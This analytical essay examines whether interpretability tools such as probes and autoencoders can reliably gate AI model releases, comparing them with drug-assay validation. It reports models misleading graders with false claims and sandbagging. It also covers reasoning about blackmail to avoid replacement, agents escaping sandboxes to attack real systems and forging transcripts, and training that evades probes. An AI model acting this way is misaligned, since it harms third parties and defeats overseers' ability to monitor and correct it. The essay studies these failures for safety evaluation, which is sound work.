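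The measure did badly on a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In that test, the model's own words revealed awareness more often than the descriptions did. The 50 tokens sampled from each transcript often missed the short passage where the model voiced its suspicion, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it. The measure can therefore miss awareness that is obvious to anyone who reads the transcript.

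Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to add these checks to later pre-release audits, but they didn't propose a threshold for failing a model. For Opus 4.6, the audit served to explain faults and show which tests the model could recognise.

### Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic used the same method to audit Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. During training, the model had to complete a programming task without macros, which are reusable shortcuts in code. It used one anyway and added a line declaring that it had not. Its written output gave no reason for the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the line as a trick to mislead it. A reviewer could have found the macro by reading the code, so the internal evidence was mainly useful for suggesting why the model added the false line.

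*Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment, describes regular internal signs of concealment and rule-breaking while the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them. *Claude Mythos Preview*, on jc-aiwiki.pages.dev, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

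Anthropic also came closer to a gate with this model. It kept the first usable version out of its staff's coding agents for 24 hours while people from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests. They tried to get the model to steal its own weights, checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities, and replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. They found no coherent misaligned goals, but a day was too short to find the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only later, as *Section 4a* notes.

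The gap between tests and real use became more general with Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real usage, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. This makes it hard to set a limit on evaluation awareness. A limit strict enough to stop a later model that used this ability to hide misconduct would also have stopped Sonnet 5, where the ability had done little visible harm.

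Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 shows how much a full audit can miss. Its system card judged the model roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests of alignment. But Mythos 5 performed worst in follow-up tests that Anthropic built after a series of security incidents involving misconduct on real computers. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, despite raising its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in that model's *System Card* (2026). The company attributed the change to the incidents, whereas no internal measurement had changed the rating.

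Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the card's treatment of alignment risk as an update to the previous assessment. This approach saves work, but an error in the earlier assessment can carry over to the new model's.

### The 2026 security incidents

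The incidents behind the new rating began in cybersecurity exercises. Evaluators gave Claude models a fictional target to break into and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July, shortly after OpenAI reported a breakout of its own. Anthropic later found a fourth case and published a detailed analysis of the first three.

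The most worrying behaviour came from Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet around it was a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and explained the attacks as honest mistakes. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

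Most of the evidence that changed Anthropic's mind was behavioural. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the episode from just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept acting outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. Only an explicit notice that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated route in 22% of runs.

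Anthropic then examined the model's activations with two tools. The first, a template lens, scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in a matched comparison. The second, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in words. Its descriptions suggested that the environment was real in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation.

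These numbers are at most suggestive. The first difference is small, and the second figure has no comparison from an exercise that was actually simulated, so it is hard to know how often the tool would produce such descriptions anyway. The researchers also searched the model's answers to follow-up questions for signs that it was rationalising, and found stable ones in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). They point out that the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might only summarise the text.

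An unreleased research model in another incident gave a similar result. Anthropic asked it whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalisation. The researchers found none in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But if that comparison group was only the 15 remaining answers, a tool that detected the sign at the same rate in both groups would still find none there about half the time.

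Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own. It most trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It does so even though written reasoning had already misled the company once during the investigation, which suggests that the internal tools still need a lot of improvement.

Nothing in the pre-release audit had suggested misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real, and that could not be solved within its permitted scope. Better internal tools might not have helped, because researchers can only read activations from situations they have thought to run, so an interpretability gate can't cover situations that the tests leave out.

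After the incidents, Anthropic added tests like these, tightened its evaluation environments and set requirements for outside partners. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company had resumed testing under the new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also discussed an incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. Evaluators in that incident had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain every case.

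### Written reasoning as a guide

The written reasoning of Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is less informative than that of earlier models from the same companies. The Mythos 5 incident shows a different problem, that a model may write plenty and still mislead its reader. Anthropic tried new monitors that review written reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the model's claims that everything was simulated led them to judge that nobody was being harmed.

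This is the strongest reason to want evidence from inside a model, but it doesn't yet justify trusting the evidence that exists. Other safeguards also did well without such evidence. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour, and its existing cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three main incidents. To prevent a repeat, a company would probably do better to switch on these safeguards than to wait for a better autoencoder.

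The OpenAI incident is evidence both for and against relying on what agents write. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days on site. Their evidence was the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and it could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. But OpenAI says that its current monitoring of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

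Henry searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. Henry, who builds probes himself, concludes that the model looked unreadable only because nobody had read it. Reading it would have been hard even with access. Google DeepMind's team says that most interpretability techniques work poorly on large models that act over long periods in complex environments. Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute. Each produces about 500 tokens of description for every token it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

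Henry counts the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as the only published case of researchers getting past a frontier model's test-aware behaviour by working on its internals. Google DeepMind's team cites its own work on why models resist being shut down, but describes that work as finding a small prompt change that stops the behaviour. This is a good way to test an explanation, but it doesn't require access to activations.

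| Case | Internal method | Finding | Independent check | Criterion and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, before release | Steering | Misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | Random directions; other sets of scenarios | No pass mark; released |
| Opus 4.6, before release | Natural language autoencoder | Awareness measure above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations | Steering; more realistic prompts | No pass mark; released |
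| Mythos Preview, in training | Natural language autoencoder | Unwritten reasoning about misleading a grader | The forbidden macro is visible in the code | No pass mark; Anthropic proceeded |
| Mythos 5, after the incident | Autoencoder and template lens | Signs of "real" in 44 of 234 actions that referred to a simulation | Edited transcripts; follow-up questions | No pass mark; the incidents themselves raised the risk rating |
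| OpenAI and Hugging Face, after the incident | None reported | None | Not applicable | Reviews relied on transcripts |

### The weight of internal evidence in a risk report

Interpretability has a modest role in Anthropic's risk reports. In one report, Anthropic argues that its model could not have undermined the company's alignment assessment. Interpretability is one of the argument's seven parts, under the title "Exploratory interpretability investigations". The others include exercises with model organisms and the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. The word "exploratory" is accurate because researchers in these audits mostly followed up whatever looked odd and chose their settings as they went.

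METR has reviewed this kind of report from outside. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would help in some places. Anthropic shared an unredacted version for the review. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the security incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. Outside reviewers with that much access can check whether Anthropic describes its findings fairly. They would also need to know how often the methods are right to decide how much weight the internal findings deserve.

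## How often is interpretability right when the answer is known?

Interpretability can be right almost always or almost never, depending on the flaw and on how much the investigator already knows about it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that caught 94% of one model's lies about a hidden goal and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. When the prompt described the customer differently, the same probe caught only 2% of the model's denials. The researchers could calculate these rates because they had planted the goal. Nobody has a collection of frontier models with confirmed hidden misalignment, so researchers measure their tools on model organisms.

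### How a planted flaw gives an error rate

To make a model organism, researchers choose a flaw, such as inventing citations, and train an ordinary model until it shows the flaw reliably. They usually also train it to deny the flaw when asked. After checking that both kinds of training worked, they hand the model to people or software without revealing the flaw.

In an audit, an investigator looks for an unknown flaw, and the score is the share of attempts that identify it. In a detection test, a probe rates answers or actions that researchers have already labelled honest or deceptive, and the score is the share of deceptive ones it catches at a chosen false alarm rate. A gate requires miss and false alarm rates for whole models, which are slightly different from both scores. Audits are especially poor at supplying false alarm rates because often every model in the test has a flaw and the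 investigator knows there is one to find.

### Auditing games

The best-known audit is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Their test model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, which score answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

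Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Two of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, and the third instead used the training data and unrestricted sampling from the model. The team that failed could only query the model, with no access to its internals or training data. Because it lacked both, the result is good evidence that access helps but weak evidence that interpretability does.

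Later work made the sparse autoencoders look less impressive. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the organism's own data but failed with one whose training data left out the invented Oxford documents. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* summarizes the resulting criticism that the autoencoders had largely served as a search engine for incriminating training data. A developer can't count on such data existing, since a real flaw might not come from any single document.

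Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave agents a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, both trained only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, it had to show that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models, rather than just list the habits. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted an automatic grader until it agreed with them, and froze it before scoring every run.

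Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the objective between 12% and 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any configuration. The natural language autoencoder's result is a real advance because the tool drew the answer from the model rather than from the training data, but a single audit still missed the objective at least 85% of the time. If ten audits were independent, at least one would succeed about 72–80% of the time, but they would all use the same natural language autoencoder and probably share its blind spots.

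The researchers also had a hint that an auditor of a new model would lack. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of its specific biases but never the concept that connected them. When agents could search the pretraining documents, they often found the Oxford paper almost immediately, which made the autoencoder nearly a distraction.

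### AuditBench

A game with one organism can't show how results vary from flaw to flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 organisms from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 behaviours that include flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and faking solutions to programming problems. They planted each behaviour either through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train each version not to confess. The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, worked for 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 attempts per model for each set of tools.

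| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of an answer, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Reading reports from Petri, an automatic behavioural auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

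None of the three best tools used the model's internals. Tools that did use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest organisms, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had only light training against confessing. On organisms whose training explicitly penalised confessions, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

Honesty steering did harm because steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the tool worked but the agent could not use it. For the model organism that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The same kind of tool raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 attempt in 16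 to 8 in 16, though dictating the start of the model's answers did better, with 15 in 16.

These scores measure a whole investigation, so a better investigator would raise them even with the same tool. They are also weak evidence about false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted flaw. An agent that must make ten guesses about a model's flaws will make ten false ones when the model has none.

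*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports the best result on the benchmark among these studies. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. Agents with one succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that reads the model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their best outside tool, so the lead may be as small as one point. An adapter is a hybrid because it changes the model's weights, but the evidence it produces is what the model then writes.

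Other games suggest that false alarms are a serious problem when researchers do measure them. In a game about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), outside access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models, and *AI safety at the frontier* reports that detection suffered from false alarms. Another study in the newsletter's January 2026 issue found that audits before deployment caught overt saboteurs, but automated agents missed subtle sabotage unless people also read the transcripts.

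### Deception probes

Probes test for something narrower than audits do, so they usually score much higher. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reports that a probe trained on activations from pairs of honest and deceptive prompts caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the cut-off. The probe gives each answer the average score of its tokens, so the cut-off should be a score that only 1% of honest answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the answers and used the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the same probe and answers, correcting the cut-off reduced detection on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

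A harder problem is that an organism may not be lying. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it lies only if it still believes otherwise. The training may have changed its belief, or taught it to repeat the sentence by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They then built 13 of their own and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected the model's behavior in unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman should choose feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French. The organisms based on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as intended in 78% of such cases.

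On these organisms, the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe did little better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie. A new probe, which reads the activation at the model's reply when it is asked whether it lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had given it an advantage by selecting answers whose reasoning revealed the lie.

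Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off, but AUC, another common measure, doesn't. AUC is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The older probe had an AUC of 0.75 on the organisms, so it usually scored lies above honest answers. But Cooney and colleagues had fixed its cut-off on ordinary chat, and that cut-off was wrong for the organisms. A gate needs a cut-off fixed in advance, so it would suffer the same failure.

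Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, largely reversed the result four months later. They used about 153,000 labelled transcripts to train larger probes that read many layers and tokens at once. After a model answered a question about its goals, they added a follow-up question, such as whether it had answered truthfully. The probe's score was the difference between its readings for the replies "Yes" and "No". They tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that underperformed at maths.

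The researchers suggest that, when asked, the maths organism may not believe it has the hidden goal. When they added an example of its behaviour to the conversation, the probe's AUC rose to 0.93. The explanation is plausible, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would see only low probe scores and would not know that an example was missing.

The drop from 94% to 2% came from the model organism Hollinsworth and colleagues built, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and behaves normally with free users. The probe detected the lie when the model denied this goal to a business customer, but found almost nothing when the model gave the same denial to a free user, perhaps because the model doesn't represent the goal as its own in that persona. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that poor understanding of such personas is currently the bottleneck for using probes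 in audits before deployment.

Probes also did well at monitoring AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a strong open model. However, the text monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, and the researchers set the cut-offs on the same data they scored. On one of the two benchmarks, they also had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to keep false positives down. These rates are per step. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate would flag about 40% of honest 50-step runs.

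### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by copying an answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies it. The researchers found the signal by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples, then built probes to detect it. They report that the probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss and generalise well beyond their training data. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

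Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, including runs in which a model recalled a known solution from memory. At these rates, a probe that flagged every run would be right most of the time. The number of additional cases a probe catches is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of clean runs it flags.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), a comparison from outside the industry, tests a monitor built on sparse autoencoder features. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 on three small models that had trained on some reward hacking. But the labels used for scoring were GPT-4o's judgments of the models' written answers, so this kind of test can show that a monitor of internals matches judgments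 of the text, but not that it detects anything those judgments missed.

### Where simpler methods did as well

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders. The team had trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts. On prompts unlike the training data, probes built from sparse autoencoder features did worse than plain linear probes on the raw activations. The team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, discussed the declining enthusiasm for the method in *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025).

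Newer results mostly confirm this. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall in AuditBench and gave no reliable benefit in the natural language autoencoder audit. The reward-hacking monitor, with F1 scores up to 0.96, shows that sparse autoencoder features can support a decent classifier, but not that they beat a plain probe. For a gate with a fixed question, a plain probe is probably the better starting point. Sparse autoencoders are still useful for suggesting questions, as with the bias against AI regulation.

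Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their best probe design with a simple baseline, the model's probability of answering "No" rather than "Yes" when asked if it had told the truth. The baseline takes very little compute and needs no activations. On the eight organisms, its median AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. However, it works only if the truth affects the model's answer, which might no longer be the case after more training in deception.

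*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* trained a very small model on arithmetic with a deliberate bug in the answer checker. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple text matching. The model had learned only obvious tricks, so the test could not show whether probes help with subtle ones. On more realistic tasks, probes would also have to beat strong text monitors. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, and the best prompted monitors reached AUCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

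Deception is hard to detect partly because it comes in several forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that matching the probe to the type of deception raised AUC by 0.108 on average. On one dataset of lies about known facts, AUC rose from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. This favours using a set of specialised probes, but a developer would then have to know which kinds of deception to prepare for. Hollinsworth and colleagues' single probe did better with broad training data, and its performance on agents was still improving when the data ran out.

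### Does an imperfect signal still help?

Nanda (2025) argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current research will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". People often turn to interpretability because they see how behavioural tests fail. Nanda called this reasoning "an isolated demand for rigor" because interpretability also has serious flaws. He proposed using interpretability as one layer of defence in a portfolio of methods.

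Nanda therefore accepts the usual reply that an imperfect signal still adds safety, and later told the 80,000 Hours podcast, "I have become a big convert to probes." The disagreement is over how much to rely on the signal. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, and a strong hope that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that it does not believe it has a certain goal. They judge the strong hope far out of reach.

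The value of adding a second test depends on whether it misses the same flawed models as the first. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of flawed models and an internal test misses 50%. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of flawed models pass both. If the internal test misses every flawed model that the behavioural test misses, 20% still pass, the same as with the behavioural test alone. In either case, the internal test adds false alarms unless the behavioural test also flags every sound model it flags. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the false alarms are independent, requiring models to pass both would stop 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of sound models.

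There is some evidence that a probe can add information beyond the model's own answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two model organisms that gave the same denial, one honestly and one falsely, and the probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. But the probe and the model's answer may both fail when the relevant persona is inactive, which is when an auditor would most want an independent check. In AuditBench, honesty steering cut the success rate by 13 points. A weak signal can make an audit worse if it takes up the investigator's time. A gate could avoid this by scoring each method separately instead of leaving one investigator to combine them.

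The rates also show why a positive probe result is stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose 10% of models have a certain flaw, and a probe's rates for individual answers held for whole models.

| Detection and false alarm rates | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 94% and 2% (the right persona) | 84% | 0.7% |
| 2% and 2% (the wrong persona) | 10% | 10% |
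| 15% and an assumed 0% (the autoencoder audit) | 100% | 9% |

In the best case, the probe would meet even a 95% threshold. But the developer doesn't know which row applies to a new model, and the absence of an alarm is reassuring only in the best case. This supports Nanda's main point and fits Anthropic's view that its internal monitors are not ready to be a primary defence. It also supports treating alarms as a reason to investigate. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that evidence from internals alone would convince other people that a model is deceptive, so a company might still need behavioural confirmation of an alarm before it accepted a costly delay.

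### From planted flaws to natural ones

All of these rates would be less useful if planted flaws differed systematically from natural ones. Planted flaws may be easier to find because narrow training leaves a clear trace. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that emerged over months of varied training might be more diffuse. Belief checks also bias the sample, because researchers can confirm a hidden belief only if some method already detects it, which excludes lies that no method can detect.

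Planted flaws may also be harder to find, because a model acting on reflex has no deceptive thought for a probe to detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a harsher style for some applicants. If a deception probe flagged nothing, nobody could tell whether it had missed deception or there was none to detect. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples of strategic deception clear enough to settle such questions, and that training more models with planted flaws doesn't remove the problem.

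Frontier training could also make the detector less effective. *AI safety at the frontier* describes research in which further training taught models to evade unseen probes when a prompt told them to. Cooney and colleagues did not train their organisms against the detectors, but they regard doing so as an important next step.

The closest thing to a natural test concerns political censorship, because the researchers did not plant the falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked open models from Chinese developers 90 questions on sensitive subjects, where the models often repeat official positions. All four types of probe reached AUCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This is encouraging, but the researchers kept only answers that a judge model had rated as maximally deceptive or fully truthful, which removed the hard cases. They also knew what the models would lie about.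 In the Mythos 5 incident, nobody knew what to look for, and the internal evidence was inconclusive.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites earlier findings that interpretability results on model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest recipe and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same base model and the same 14 behaviours. Training a new frontier model differs from either recipe far more than the two recipes differ from each other.

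## How do drug makers qualify a measurement before it may decide?

A drug company cannot use a laboratory test to release a batch of medicine until it has shown that the test meets criteria it set beforehand. It must also show, separately, that its factory can make the medicine consistently. If a trial uses a measurement as a substitute for patients' health, regulators also want evidence that the measurement predicts how patients will fare. Researchers have done some of the first kind of testing for dishonesty probes, but very little to show that probe readings predict the outcomes they would stand in for. Most of the drug standards come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules.

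### Validating the instrument

ICH's *Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2023), known as Q2(R2), covers the tests that companies use to release commercial medicines and check their stability. Before the validation study begins, the company writes a protocol that states the test's purpose, which of the test's properties the study will check, and the criterion for each.

| Property | Plain meaning | How a drug laboratory checks it |
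|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The test responds to its target and not to similar things | Run it on closely related substances, or compare it with a method that works on another principle |
| Accuracy | Results are close to the true value | Add a known amount of the impurity and see how much the test finds |
| Precision | Repeated measurements agree | Take at least six measurements at one level or nine across the range, then vary the day, analyst and equipment |
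| Range | The interval over which the test is accurate and precise enough | Measure at least five concentrations spread across it |
| Detection limit | The smallest amount that the test can detect | Compare very weak samples with blanks |
| Robustness | The test still works when conditions vary a little | Deliberately change settings such as temperature or flow rate |

The properties a company must check depend on the type of test. A test that identifies a substance normally needs only specificity. A limit test, which checks whether an impurity exceeds a permitted amount, needs specificity and a detection limit. A test that measures the exact amount also needs accuracy and precision. A gate that passes a model when few of its answers look dishonest is closest to a limit test, so its detection limit is crucial, but studies of probes usually report other figures.

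ICH has extra rules for tests that calculate one result from many inputs, such as a light spectrum with hundreds of wavelengths. A probe is one such test because it turns thousands of activation values into one score. The drug company fits the calculation on one set of samples, tunes it by internal testing and validates it on independent samples. The true values for those samples usually come from a reference method, which must match or exceed the performance the company expects from the new test.

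The companion guideline on developing tests, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023), adds that similar principles could apply to neural networks but does not work out the details. It also covers tests that worked during validation but fail later. Laboratories run a system suitability test on known materials alongside the real samples, and if it fails, the day's results are invalid. The instrument check in the earlier example of a gate has the same purpose.

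For tests with many inputs, laboratories can also check whether a new sample resembles the ones used to build the test. One measure of this is the Mahalanobis distance. If the activations used to train a probe have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, a new activation a is at distance

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

This measures how far the activation a is from the average, relative to the usual spread in that direction. If the distance exceeded a preset limit, the probe would return "no result" instead of a low and falsely reassuring score. This check would help only if activations are also unusual when the probe fails, which someone would have to test.

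### A specification for a dishonesty probe

The EMA recommends that developers write down what a measurement must achieve before they choose a technology. Suppose a company wants to question a new model about its goals before giving staff access. It will ask 500 questions and needs to know whether more than 5% of the answers are lies. The criteria below are illustrative.

| Property | Experiment | Acceptance criterion |
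|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Run the probe on honest mistakes, fiction, role play and honest discussion of lying | It flags at most 3% of each group |
| Accuracy | Run it on 20 model organisms built by people who did not build the probe | With the cut-off fixed, it catches at least 80% of lies in every organism |
| Precision | Three teams repeat the whole procedure on the same model | Their detection rates differ by at most 5 points |
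| Range | Repeat the accuracy experiment across personas, languages and answer lengths | The accuracy criterion holds in every combination |
| Detection limit | Mix lies and honest answers in known proportions | It detects a set with 5% lies in at least 95% of repeats |
| Robustness | Reword the questions, move to a neighbouring layer, compress the weights | Detection falls by at most 5 points |

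There is little evidence on specificity. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured their low false alarm rate on ordinary honest answers, which are the easy case. The rigged calculation in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit was a harder case, because the descriptions mentioned deception although the model had probably not planned any. The field has no standard collection of cases that look deceptive but aren't. Where one method can't discriminate well enough, ICH recommends combining it with others. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would be an obvious choice to combine with a probe.

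To test accuracy, chemists add a known amount of impurity to a clean sample. Model organisms are the nearest equivalent in interpretability. Researchers have already scored probes on small sets of them, but they lack a good reference method. Even Cooney and colleagues' Qwen organisms acted on their supposed hidden beliefs in only 78% of checks. If the labels are right only about that often, researchers can't use them to show that a probe is right 95% of the time.

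A fixed probe always gives the same activation the same score, so imprecision comes from the model writing new answers, someone picking different questions or a team retraining the probe. Agreement between laboratories is harder still to achieve. In Cooney and colleagues' replication, correcting the cut-off alone lowered one probe's detection rate by more than 20 points. A proper trial would give several teams the same written procedure and model, and compare their results.

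The best probe has failed most clearly on range. It detected a model's lies to business customers but almost none of the same lies to free users. The type of customer is part of the sample, not a setting of the instrument, so in ICH's terms the probe was valid for one kind of sample and useless for another. Researchers could map such failures for the personas they think of, but they have no list of all the personas a frontier model can adopt.

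The detection limit can be calculated from rates that researchers already report. Suppose a probe flags a share f of honest answers and a share d of lies. If a share p of N answers are lies, it should flag about f + p(d − f) of them. One of ICH's formulas for the detection limit is

DL = 3.3σ / S,

where σ is the noise in a blank sample and S is how steeply the signal rises with the amount present. For the probe, S = d − f, and with independent answers σ = √(f(1 − f)/N). The factor of 3.3 corresponds to roughly 5% false alarms and 5% misses if the noise is constant.

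With Hollinsworth and colleagues' rates for business customers (d = 94% and f = 2%) and 500 answers, σ is 0.0063, S is 0.92 and the detection limit is about 2.2% lies. The real limit would be somewhat higher, because the noise grows as flags become more common and one model's answers aren't fully independent, but it would probably still meet the 5% requirement. For free users, d and f are both about 2%, so S is zero and no number of answers would reveal the lies. This calculation also counts every lie equally, although one lie about a plan to escape oversight could matter more than fifty about flattery. There is no agreed unit for the seriousness of dishonesty comparable to the weight chemists use to measure an impurity.

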